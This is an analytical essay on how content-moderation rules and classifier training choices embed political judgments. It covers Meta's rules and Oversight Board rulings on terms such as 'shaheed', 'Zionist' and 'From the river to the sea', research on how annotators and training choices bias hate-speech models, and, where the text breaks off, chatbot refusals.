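The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for those who die in accidents, wars or terrorist attacks, and as a given name. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Until 2024, Meta removed any post that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous organizations and individuals. The exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply, and each removal brought a severe strike.

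The Oversight Board's March 2024 advisory opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, gives examples of posts that Meta's rule on the word covered. Meta would remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road if the road's name included *shaheed* and the name of someone Meta had designated as dangerous. It would also remove a human rights activist's report that a state had executed a designated person without trial, if the report called the person *shaheed*. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

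Meta knew that it was removing harmless speech, particularly by Arabic speakers. It kept the ban because moderators and software can't reliably judge each author's intention across so many posts. A review that began in 2020 ended without agreement, and in February 2023 Meta asked the Board for advice.

The Board called the ban disproportionate. It recommended removing such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intent or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Even then, the usual exceptions should apply. Meta had proposed six signals, including any military language, which the Board considered too broad.

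Researchers working for the Board examined more than 12,000 public posts from after 7 October 2023 that contained the word and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed group. This is good evidence that the word usually has an innocent meaning, but much weaker evidence of how people use it for listed individuals. The researchers could see only posts still online, and Meta would already have removed many of those supporting Hamas.

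Groups that monitor antisemitism, including CyberWell, warned the Board about terrorist propaganda and violence against Jews. Some Board members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify attackers, which can attract recruits. Others preferred caution because nobody had adequate data on the harm from the word or the number of harmless posts removed. The majority replied that the ban clearly harmed speech, while no research showed that the word caused violence. They added that Meta would still remove explicit glorification.

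Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* records that the company tested the proposal on real posts and then agreed in July 2024 to adopt it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Combat Antisemitism Movement accused Meta of double standards towards Jews.

The Board's data team later found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views, a figure repeated in Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). The increase fits what the change was meant to do, but events in the region also affect how often people write about the dead. The figure doesn't distinguish mourning from glorification, so it can't settle the disagreement within the Board.

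The ban probably also made the classifier less accurate. According to the Board, it led to more mistaken removals of posts about people who weren't on the list, because it discouraged anyone from considering context. A model trained on those decisions would likely have learned to treat the word itself as a violation.

### "Zionist"

A week after announcing the *shaheed* change, Meta widened its rule on hate speech about "Zionists". The company lets users insult supporters of a political movement but not people of a particular religion or nationality. Some people use "Zionist" for supporters of a Jewish state, while others use it in place of "Jew" or "Israeli".

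Meta previously treated "Zionist" as a substitute for "Jew" or "Israeli" only when a post compared Zionists to rats or when the context made the meaning clear, as in "Today the Jews celebrate Passover. I hate those Zionists." Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum* (2024) extended the rule to claims that Zionists run the world or control the media, comparisons to pigs, filth or vermin, calls for physical harm, denials that they exist, and mockery for having a disease. Meta consulted 145 people and organisations and found no consensus on what the word means. It chose these categories because it found that such attacks were often aimed at Jews or Israelis.

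The World Jewish Congress called the change "much-needed" (Israel Hayom, 2024). 7amleh, Jewish Voice for Peace and others objected in a joint statement (7amleh, 2024) that many Jews are anti-Zionists and many Zionists aren't Jewish, so the rule could suppress criticism of a political ideology. They acknowledged that Meta had not completely equated Zionism with Judaism. Amnesty International had earlier warned against a blanket ban on criticising Zionists, which Meta did not adopt.

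A swap test would show an asymmetry here, because "Zionists are vermin" now breaks the rule, while the same insult about supporters of an ordinary political party might not. Meta argues that the sentences aren't equivalent, since "Republican" is not a common code word for a religious group. The distinction is reasonable, and the claims about controlling the world closely follow old conspiracy theories about Jews. To apply it fairly, Meta would also have to protect Muslims when people use words such as "jihadi" to mean "Muslim". Its general rule on substitute terms would allow this, but the update doesn't include any such words.

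The rule is harder to apply to "Zionists are war criminals". Meta prohibits comparing a nationality to criminals, but it recognised that this sentence may be about a government or an army and asked the Oversight Board for guidance.

### "From the river to the sea"

The slogan "From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel and the Palestinian territories. Many Palestinians and their supporters use it to call for equal rights or an independent state. Many Jews hear it as a call to destroy Israel and expel or kill its Jewish population. Hamas included it in its 2017 charter, but the phrase is older than Hamas.

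The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) reviewed three Facebook posts and comments that Meta had left up. One had about eight million views and had been reported by 937 users. The Board unanimously agreed that all three should stay up, because each contained signs of solidarity with Palestinians and none supported Hamas or called for violence.

They disagreed about posts whose meaning is less clear. The majority said the phrase alone should not lead to removal or even trigger a review. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorified Hamas unless the post clearly indicated otherwise, because the 7 October attack had changed how people would understand the phrase.

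That choice would affect many posts. Researchers found 82,082 uses in English on public Facebook pages, groups and accounts in about six months after the attack, up from 1,400 in the six months before. If half of those posts gave no clear sign either way, the minority's presumption would remove about 41,000, while the majority's approach would leave them up. Uses in Arabic rose only from 1,600 to 2,880, so comparing error rates in Arabic and Hebrew would miss most of the effect.

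The presumption would also have made the rule depend on which groups Meta lists. The 1977 platform of Likud, now Israel's ruling party, said that between the sea and the Jordan "there will only be Israeli sovereignty". Both slogans can express a claim to all the land, but the presumption could not apply to Likud's, because Likud isn't a listed group. A supporter of the minority's view could reply that many Jews saw the 7 October attack as an attempt to carry out the other slogan.

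The Media Line's *As Meta’s Oversight Board Clears Palestinian Slogan for Use, Critics Warn of Genocide Implications* reports strong opposition to the decision. Governments have also disagreed about whether to allow the slogan. Meta restricted posts containing it in Germany after officials there requested this under local law.

### Soldiers, rebels and nationalities

Comparing these rules with Meta's treatment of other conflicts can show whether the company treats similar cases the same way. Two removals from the Syrian war suggest that it treats armies and rebels very differently. In late 2024, as Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a listed group, was advancing on Damascus, Facebook removed a video in which an HTS commander told President Bashar al-Assad's soldiers that they could only die, flee or defect. It also removed an image quoting the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who urged his fighters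 not to waste a bullet "except in the chests of your enemy".

In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), the Oversight Board agreed that both posts broke Meta's rules. The majority still ordered the company to restore them, because people in a fast-moving war needed information that Assad's government was restricting. A minority thought the posts contained orders to kill and would do little to help civilians stay safe.

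The Board also pointed out that Meta allows calls for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies, whatever either side has done. In Syria, this meant that Assad's supporters could call for attacks on HTS, but HTS supporters could not call for attacks on Assad's forces, who with their allies had killed the vast majority of the war's victims. In Gaza, the same distinction protects Israeli soldiers but not Hamas fighters. A classifier that scored calls to attack the two very differently would be applying the rule correctly.

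After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Reuters reported that Meta would make a temporary exception to its rules and let users in some countries call for violence against Russian soldiers, using phrases such as "death to the Russian invaders". Meta continued to prohibit credible threats against Russian civilians, and it soon said that the exception applied only within Ukraine. Meta said the exception protected people's ability to express resistance to an invading army.

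Syrians fighting Assad and Palestinians under Israeli occupation could make a similar argument, but Meta announced no comparable exception for them. The cases differ in that Ukrainians were supporting their own country's army against a foreign state, while HTS and Hamas have records of abusing or killing civilians. That difference could justify a ban on praising HTS or Hamas, but it is a weaker reason for stopping a civilian with no connection to either group from wishing death on soldiers who are bombing their town.

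Kurds face a similar problem to Palestinians, because the US lists the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought the Turkish state for decades. In 2021 the Oversight Board considered an Instagram post that asked people to discuss the solitary confinement of the party's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, in a Turkish prison. Instagram had removed it as support for a dangerous person. Meta, then called Facebook, discovered that it had lost an internal rule allowing discussion of such prisoners' conditions when it moved to a new review system in 2018. Moderators had spent three years without an exception the company meant them to apply. Meta's public policy now allows discussion of listed people's human rights.

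Meta's policy gives "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir" as an example of forbidden glorification. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and the US lists Hizbul Mujahideen as a terrorist organisation. Users can still call peacefully for Kashmir's independence and say that India's army is winning. But a statement about who is winning could be a prediction, a fear or a boast, and treating it as a boast makes the conflict harder to discuss. It is unknown how often Meta removes such posts from Kashmiris.

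The rules on nationality provide a more direct comparison. In September 2024 the Oversight Board's *New Decision Sets Out Nuanced Approach to Allow Content Criticizing State Actions* announced its rulings on three posts that Meta had removed:

| Post | Board's decision |
|---|---|
| Russians and Americans are "criminals", but Americans are more "honorable" because they admit it | Restore |
| "Genocide … all Israelis are criminals", in a discussion of the war in Gaza | Keep down |
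| "All Indians" are rapists, under a video of men looking at a woman | Keep down |

The Board decided that the first post was probably about governments and the others about people. It suggested that words like "all" point to an attack on a whole population, while references to soldiers, officials or atrocity crimes point to criticism of a state. The Ukrainian organisation OPORA describes an earlier ruling that fits this approach, in which the Board allowed a comparison of Russian soldiers with Nazis as a reasonable allegation about the army's behaviour.

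The Israeli case is harder to classify because two of the Board's own signals conflict. Genocide is an atrocity crime, and the post replied to a comment about the war, yet the Board found no sign of criticism of the Israeli state. The word "all" supports removal, and the user may well have meant every Israeli, but annotators could reasonably label the post either way.

Meta responded in *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024) that it would explore an exception for criticism of states. The Board said its decision did not cover the word "Zionists", which left open the question Meta had raised in July.

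### Which definition of antisemitism?

When a language model's rule is a written definition, that definition can contain a political judgment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition and tested them on 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had used the same definition to label 1,953 of the tweets (17%) as antisemitic.

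The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, with an F1 score of 0.66. The researchers had told it to consider sarcasm, quotations and whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and they took the majority answer from 30 runs. A model that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.29. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.66 would mean that about a third of the flagged tweets were not antisemitic and the model missed about a third of the antisemitic tweets. The models tested are older than the ones companies use now.

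The researchers also studied 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified in the same way. One said that weapons made in Israel "are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing". Every model flagged it, although the annotators had judged it not antisemitic under the definition. The models also flagged tweets that misspelled "likes" as "kikes" and one about the baseball player Kiké Hernández. A better model could avoid all these mistakes without changing the definition.

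Some disagreements would remain even if a model applied its rules perfectly. The IHRA definition of antisemitism lists claiming that "the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor" as an example. It also says that criticism of Israel similar to that of any other country isn't antisemitic. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some people find these statements contradictory.

The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which a group of scholars published in 2021 as an alternative to the IHRA definition, says that neither opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism nor supporting equal rights for everyone "between the river and the sea" is antisemitic in itself. It does consider denying Jews in Israel the right to live there as equals antisemitic. A tweet calling Israel's existence racist could therefore violate a rule based on the IHRA definition but be allowed under one based on the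 Declaration.

Patel and colleagues did not test a second definition, but invented figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose a model flags 1,953 tweets, 1,289 of them correctly. If 150 of those correct flags are for tweets criticising Israel that only the first definition treats as antisemitic, switching to the second turns them into false positives and cuts precision from 66% to 58%. Supporters of the first definition would say that these tweets are antisemitic and had merely been relabelled as criticism.

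Five of the eight models referred to the Alliance's definition when the researchers asked them to define antisemitism without giving them one. Leaving the definition out therefore doesn't make a model neutral, and a company that simply tells a model to remove antisemitic posts may be relying on the Alliance's definition without having chosen it.

### Does the law require the list?

Rules based on a list of groups burden people governed by a listed group, as BSR noted of Palestinians under Hamas. Under Meta's rules, sharing a listed group's official statements counts as support unless the post is clearly news, neutral discussion or condemnation. The Oversight Board adds that people living under such groups might speak of them respectfully to stay safe. Meta's internal guidance permits more than its public policy does, including posts about elections, ceasefires, disaster relief and local services.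 But users cannot see the guidance or the list, so they may avoid subjects that Meta would allow.

Defenders of these rules argue that the law requires them. US law makes it a crime to knowingly provide services to a listed foreign terrorist organisation, which is a strong reason not to let Hamas run accounts but a much weaker reason to remove praise from someone unconnected to it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court said that the law does not cover independent advocacy. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, criminalise certain kinds of glorification, but Meta could comply by blocking a post only there.

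Meta's decisions also suggest it had a choice. It narrowed the rule on praise in 2023 and the rule on *shaheed* in 2024, and neither change required a new US law. By May 2025 it was allowing positive references to al-Sharaa, by then Syria's interim president, although the US did not remove HTS from its list of foreign terrorist organisations until July.

A better defence is that groups which behave differently don't deserve equal treatment. Hamas-led fighters deliberately killed civilians, and a rule against celebrating that massacre isn't biased just because it affects more supporters of one side. For similar reasons, white nationalists have more posts removed than their opponents do under the same policy.

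This argument supports distinguishing groups that target civilians from those that don't, as Meta's two tiers try to do. It gives less support to exempting states, since armies can target civilians too. The United Nations reported crimes against humanity by Assad's government, yet one of the Syrian users complained that Facebook had allowed pictures and quotations of Assad throughout the war. Meta could reply that states have legal authority to use force and that people need to discuss their own governments, but the second reason also applies to people in Gaza, who needed to discuss the authorities that governed them.

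## How do annotators and training choices put political judgments into a model?

Two companies could adopt the same written rule and end up with classifiers that treat Greens and Blues differently. To turn the rule into a finished model, staff write labelling instructions, choose examples, recruit annotators, merge their answers, pick a language model to build on and often add artificial examples. Some also train the model on people's preferences. Any of these decisions can change which political posts the model flags, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

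### Turning the rule into instructions

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation system. When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgment and labeled inconsistently. The team therefore wrote detailed definitions and held regular sessions to settle borderline cases. The hateful content category covers threats and insults aimed at "specific chosen groups" because of their identity, but not neutral statements about a group or hate speech quoted for commentary.

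Detailed instructions make annotators more consistent, but the people who write them still have to judge which groups the instructions cover. OpenAI also scored annotators against labels from its own auditors, so an annotator who disagreed with the auditors about a political insult was counted as wrong.

The label "hate speech" can also cover very different things. HateCheck, the test set that Wang and Song used, counts only abuse of protected groups as hate. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that includes false statements that damage a person's reputation. Falsely accusing a presidential candidate of a crime would be hate speech under this definition but not under HateCheck's. A classifier trained on the paper's labels might therefore protect politicians as well as minorities.

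### Choosing which posts to label

Only 0.017% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled contained hateful threats, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about two. To find more, the company supplemented random prompts with ones that its current model scored either above a threshold or close to 0.5, where it was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many violating examples.

The method can also preserve a model's blind spots. Suppose the current model recognises threats against Blues but scores a new slang term for attacking Greens at 0.05. Annotators will see many threats against Blues, and the next model will get better at catching them. But annotators will see the slang only in the random part of the sample.

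OpenAI's quality checks had a similar weakness. Auditors reviewed examples that annotators had labelled as violations or that the model had scored above 50%, so the checks would not catch a threat that both the annotators and the model had missed. Purely random sampling would not favour violations the model already recognises, but it would supply too few threats to train on.

### Choosing who labels them

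Suppose 80% of Greens and 20% of Blues consider a post hateful. A company shows it to ten annotators and uses the majority answer. If seven are Greens and three are Blues, the expected number of votes for "hateful" is

$$7 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.2 = 6.2.$$

A panel of three Greens and seven Blues would cast an average of 3.8 "hateful" votes. Over 1,000 posts like this one, the mostly Green panels would reach a "hateful" majority about 720 times and the mostly Blue panels about 90 times. The difference comes entirely from who was recruited, since no annotator's views changed.

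A seven-to-three partisan split among annotators is realistic. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues first recruited 117 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, without regard to party. Of these, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. For the main study, the researchers required at least six people from each group among the 20 who rated each comment.

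The main study covered 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats and independents agreed most about what was offensive, but even their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Agreement was lower on abortion and guns. These figures probably exaggerate disagreement over ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately included many that nine automated classifiers had disagreed about.

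They also asked people to predict what would offend supporters of other parties, which they call vicarious offence. Democrats and independents largely agreed about what would offend Republicans, but both groups were often wrong. Companies that measure quality by agreement between annotators could miss this kind of error, because a panel without Republicans could give consistent answers about what offends Republicans and still be mistaken.

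Annotators can also be offended by a comment without wanting it removed. In the general sample, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban only 23% of the comments they found offensive, and independents 17%. A platform that trained a classifier on these offence labels and deleted everything it flagged would remove at least four times as many comments as the annotators wanted.

Conservative annotators rate some kinds of posts more harshly than liberal annotators do, and other kinds less harshly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. More conservative participants rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.44) but swearing as more offensive (0.17). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, but politics was no longer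 significantly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts.

In the first study, participants' scores on a scale of racist beliefs were the strongest predictor of low racism ratings (a correlation of −0.57). The scale counts denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief, but that denial is also a political position. One of the five anti-Black posts asked why there is no white history month, and some conservatives would dispute that this is anti-Black. Others are much harder to defend, such as one expressing a dislike of Black doctors. The correlations are good evidence that beliefs affect labels, but they can't establish whose labels are right.

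Later studies make it harder to predict how a particular group will label posts. Wang and colleagues had 34 people label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, with three labels per post. More conservative annotators were slightly more likely to choose "hate speech" (a correlation of about 0.14). But only six annotators were conservative and three were Republicans, so the habits of a few people could have produced this result. The study's broad definition of hate speech, which covered attacks on politicians, may also have affected it.

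*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content targeting Asians as less toxic than group members did, but rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. For those last three groups, recruiting annotators from the targeted group could therefore lead to fewer removals. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined four datasets on toxicity and hate speech and found that annotators' gender and race had significant effects. Annotators also disagreed more when their groups were further apart, such as the non-religious and the very religious.

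Sap and colleagues report that the creators of certain hate speech datasets, including one of Sap's own, deliberately chose annotators with liberal views. This may make the labels more consistent, but a model can then score well on the dataset by matching liberals' judgments.

### Merging the answers

The rule for combining votes can matter as much as the choice of annotators. The table shows how likely a panel of three is to label the same disputed post hateful, given that 80% of Greens and 20% of Blues consider it hateful.

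| Votes needed for "hateful" | Two Greens, one Blue | One Green, two Blues |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 87% |
| Two | 70% | 30% |
| Three | 13% | 3% |

Most datasets label each item by majority vote, which leaves annotators' disagreements out of the labels used to train the model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

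Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these, they disagreed only about whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive", which matters if a platform bans one and allows the other. On the other 545, at least one annotator considered the post normal while another considered it offensive or hateful.

Most of the disagreement between "hate speech" and "offensive" came from annotators who looked at the same evidence and drew the line in different places, not from carelessness. Annotators had also highlighted the words that supported their answers, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, both people had highlighted more than half of the words that either had marked.

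The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on the data. The standard version, trained on majority labels, was 80% accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed and 58% accurate on posts where they had disagreed. Training on the proportion of votes for each label did not help. A version that learned each annotator's labeling habits separately and averaged the predictions was only 55% accurate on the disputed posts.

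Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the labels and that later adjustments to the model cannot fix it. This is plausible, but the test puts the alternatives at a disadvantage because it still treats the majority label as correct, so a model that accurately represented a two-to-one split would get little credit. The third version was also much less confident when it confused "hate speech" and "offensive" (0.50 against 0.71), so it could help a platform decide which posts to send to a person.

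### What the model had already read

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether the politics of the unlabelled text a model first learns from affects its moderation. They further trained separate copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on left-wing or right-wing news or Reddit posts, after filtering out text that looked hateful. They then trained every copy on the same labelled hate speech.

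On one of the two hate speech datasets, the copies' overall balanced accuracy ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%, but the differences were larger when the researchers separated the results by targeted group.

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Christians | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
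| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning copies did better on hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones did slightly better on hate against white people. The pattern does not hold for men, where one right-leaning copy came first and the other last. Most of the gaps are one or two points, and even the overall scores have margins of up to 0.7 points, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

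In a separate test on misinformation, the left-leaning copies were stricter with false statements from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from left-leaning media. The right-leaning copies did the opposite. Because only the extra text differed, the experiment is good evidence that pretraining can affect moderation. But the researchers deliberately used one-sided text, so the effects could be smaller or different in a commercial model trained on a wide mixture.

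Feng and colleagues also used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, to place models on a political map. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in 14 languages with varied prompts. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format, so such placements need caution. A model that answers at random also lands in the centre on average, so a model that appears moderate may not understand the questions. Feng and colleagues' moderation results avoid this problem because they don't depend on the questionnaire.

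A developer who tries to balance left-wing and right-wing text first has to decide which sources belong on each side and where the centre is. Removing all political text would make the model worse at recognising political insults.

### Adding artificial examples

Early versions of OpenAI's moderation model classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Hateful posts often mention such demographic groups, so the model had learned to treat the mention itself as evidence of hate.

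Markov and colleagues corrected this with template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled a sentence hateful if its subject was a demographic group, such as Latinos, and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. They meant the contrast to teach the model that neither the group's name nor the insult is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the model's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well, across all thresholds, a model finds violations without flagging harmless text, and a perfect model scores 1. The correction made the model more accurate overall, at least by OpenAI's own labels.

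Brian Chau argued in UnHerd (2022) that such data could suppress facts that conflict with progressive views. He pointed to the World Values Survey, where people in different countries differ in how self-interested they consider themselves, and predicted that OpenAI's filter would treat a report of such differences as hate. He thought the researchers were following the categories of American discrimination law, and did not accuse them of partisanship.

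OpenAI's written definitions contradict Chau on the survey, because they exempt neutral statements about groups. But a model learns from examples, and the templates Chau quoted pair a group with a negative word only in sentences labelled hateful. A model could wrongly learn to label any such pairing hateful, including one in a survey report. Chau did not test this, but an auditor could by giving the model accurate sentences about survey results.

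His broader charge is harder to dismiss, because someone had to decide whether "Republicans are selfish" belongs with the sentence about Latinos, with the one about the blanket, or in neither set. If the templates covered demographic groups but not parties, that would help explain why insults to political groups scored so low in Rozado's January 2023 test, though OpenAI's other training data could have produced the same pattern.

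Leaving the model uncorrected would also have had political effects, because it would have kept flagging harmless mentions of Black women. Republicans could reasonably object to how OpenAI chose which groups the correction covered, but that is a reason to extend the correction to them or explain why party membership is different, not to keep the original error.

### Rewarding the preferred answer

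Companies often train language models on human feedback. People compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the company trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If annotators compare the verdicts "hateful" and "not hateful" on the disputed post, a standard reward model fits

$$P(\text{prefer "hateful"}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_H - r_N)}},$$

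where the two r terms are the rewards for "hateful" and "not hateful".

If each camp prefers the verdict it agrees with, 62% of preferences from the mostly Green pool favour "hateful", which makes the reward for that verdict about 0.49 higher than the reward for the opposite one. A model trained only to maximise reward would then answer "hateful" every time, rather than 62% of the time. With the mostly Blue pool, it would always give the opposite verdict. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

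There is little evidence that annotators' political judgments pass into a model through training. Debevc and colleagues mention annotators' preferences as a possible reason why models lean left, and Feng and colleagues suggest that human feedback may explain part of the difference between older and newer models. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that reward models hide disagreement as majority votes do. None of them ran the most direct test, which would be to train otherwise identical models on feedback from different political groups.

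### Models told to take a side

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change models' apparent politics without retraining them. The researchers gave six models short descriptions of invented people, asked the models to answer the Political Compass Test as those people, and chose 400 politically extreme personas for each model. The models then took on these personas to classify thousands of texts and memes.

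Political personas hardly changed average accuracy on text. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the kinds of mistakes did change. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 36.7% of general texts as hate speech with left-libertarian personas and 31.5% with right-authoritarian ones. With the left-libertarian personas, it missed fewer hateful texts (about 17% against 26%), but the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged more harmless ones (about 24% against 20%). These two differences nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figures.

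The differences were larger for political abuse. The researchers used 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. The table shows the share that Llama 3.1 70B classified as hateful.

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

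In each row, the model caught more abuse when its persona was on the target's side. Qwen2.5-32B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead flagged more abuse of every political group when it had a left-wing persona. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same verdict under all 400 of its personas for only 25 of the 688 posts.

These results show how an operator could bias a model, deliberately or carelessly, by describing a moderator's identity in a prompt, but not how biased the models are without such instructions. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) blurs this distinction when it warns that different models may lean towards certain perspectives. The personas were also extreme. Because the political posts were all labelled hateful, the test could not show whether a model given a persona would wrongly flag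 harmless posts by that persona's opponents. Debevc and colleagues later found that political personas had modest effects on hate speech detection compared with model size and the group under attack.

### Perspective API from labels to grades

Perspective API combines several of these choices. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

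Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The labelling instructions required only one of these two conditions, so an annotator could mark a rude comment as toxic even if it would keep an argument going, or a polite one because it might drive people away.

The difference matters in politics, where many people stay to argue with comments that others find unbearable. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on those feeds. Even the public definition did not specify whose departure counted. An insult to Greens might drive Greens out of a discussion while attracting Blues.

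Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. Outsiders could measure the tool's errors but not trace them to the annotators, the instructions or the choice of text, which is one reason its high scores for German remain unexplained. Sap and colleagues tried to infer whose views the tool reflected by comparing its scores with their participants' ratings of how racist anti-Black posts were. The scores matched the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs slightly better (a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.17 for the others), but both correlations are weak and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

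Jigsaw also updated the model without giving it version numbers. It announced updates only in an online group and said it could not cover all of them there. The silent retraining changed the labels of thousands of test prompts and the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark, so a developer's model could move up or down even if its output had not changed.

Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to remove toxic text before training language models, and researchers used it to grade finished models' writing. Suppose it flags 10% of harmless text in a dialect that mostly Greens speak and 1% of other harmless text. Filtering removes a larger share of the Greens' text, so the new model learns less of the dialect. When Perspective then grades the model's writing, it is ten times as likely to flag harmless answers in the dialect as other harmless answers. A model that avoids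 the dialect therefore looks safer, and developers can't tell from the grades that the filter made a mistake.

This could plausibly have happened to African American English and to writing about LGBTQ+ people, both of which Perspective flagged too often. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that such filtering disproportionately removes both kinds of text. But they acknowledge that their account of the whole loop rests on qualitative evidence, and they did not measure how much the loop changed any model's behaviour.

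Perspective's failings are unusually visible partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors. It published its own finding that the tool scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Many rival services may have had the same problems, but we know less about their annotators and training data.

### Was a neutral choice available?

According to the University of Queensland announcement, "neutral arbiters" should oversee important moderation decisions. A panel of five Greens and five Blues seems to fit that description because neither party has an advantage, but its label for the disputed post would be a matter of luck. The panel would produce a majority for "hateful" about 34% of the time, a majority against 34% of the time and a tie otherwise.

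A panel balanced by party can be unbalanced in other ways. A religious minority that makes up 2% of the population would have, on average, one member for every five ten-person panels. Its members would almost never have enough votes to decide what counts as abuse of their religion. Giving them more places would help, but someone would have to decide which minorities qualify and how many places each deserves.

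Treating two parties equally is easier than defining hate neutrally. OpenAI could have included both Democrats and Republicans in its templates or left both out. Including them would have classed party insults as hate speech, while leaving them out would not have. Conservatives and progressives could each object to either choice, even though both choices would have treated the parties equally.

Some of the choices were simply mistakes. The words "black women." are not hateful under any sensible rule, and Jigsaw had no good reason to train its model on a different definition from the one it gave the public. It could also have attached a version number to each Perspective score without favouring anyone.

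## Do chatbots' own refusals differ by country and political side?

When a chatbot declines to draft a petition, it applies a content rule to a request, much as a platform applies one to a post. The chatbot's rule covers help with writing and organising as well as finished text. It is harder to audit because usually only the user sees a refusal, while other people may notice that a post has been removed.

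### Model or filter?

A refusal can come from the language model's own training or from a separate filter. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found signs of both in the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused some requests in ordinary sentences and others with an error code and the message "Content Exists Risk". OpenAI's GPT-5 also sometimes returned an undocumented error message. An error code suggests a filter, but a refusal in ordinary sentences could also come from one, since a company can make its filter return any text.

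OpenAI offers developers its language models and its moderation endpoint separately, so Dai and colleagues could test each alone. To approximate ChatGPT's website, where users can't separate the two, they counted a text as refused if either component rejected it.

A filter on the company's servers affects only the company's own service, but a refusal trained into a model remains when others download and run that model, so it can also affect people who never visit the company's website.

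### The same petition in Toronto and Beijing

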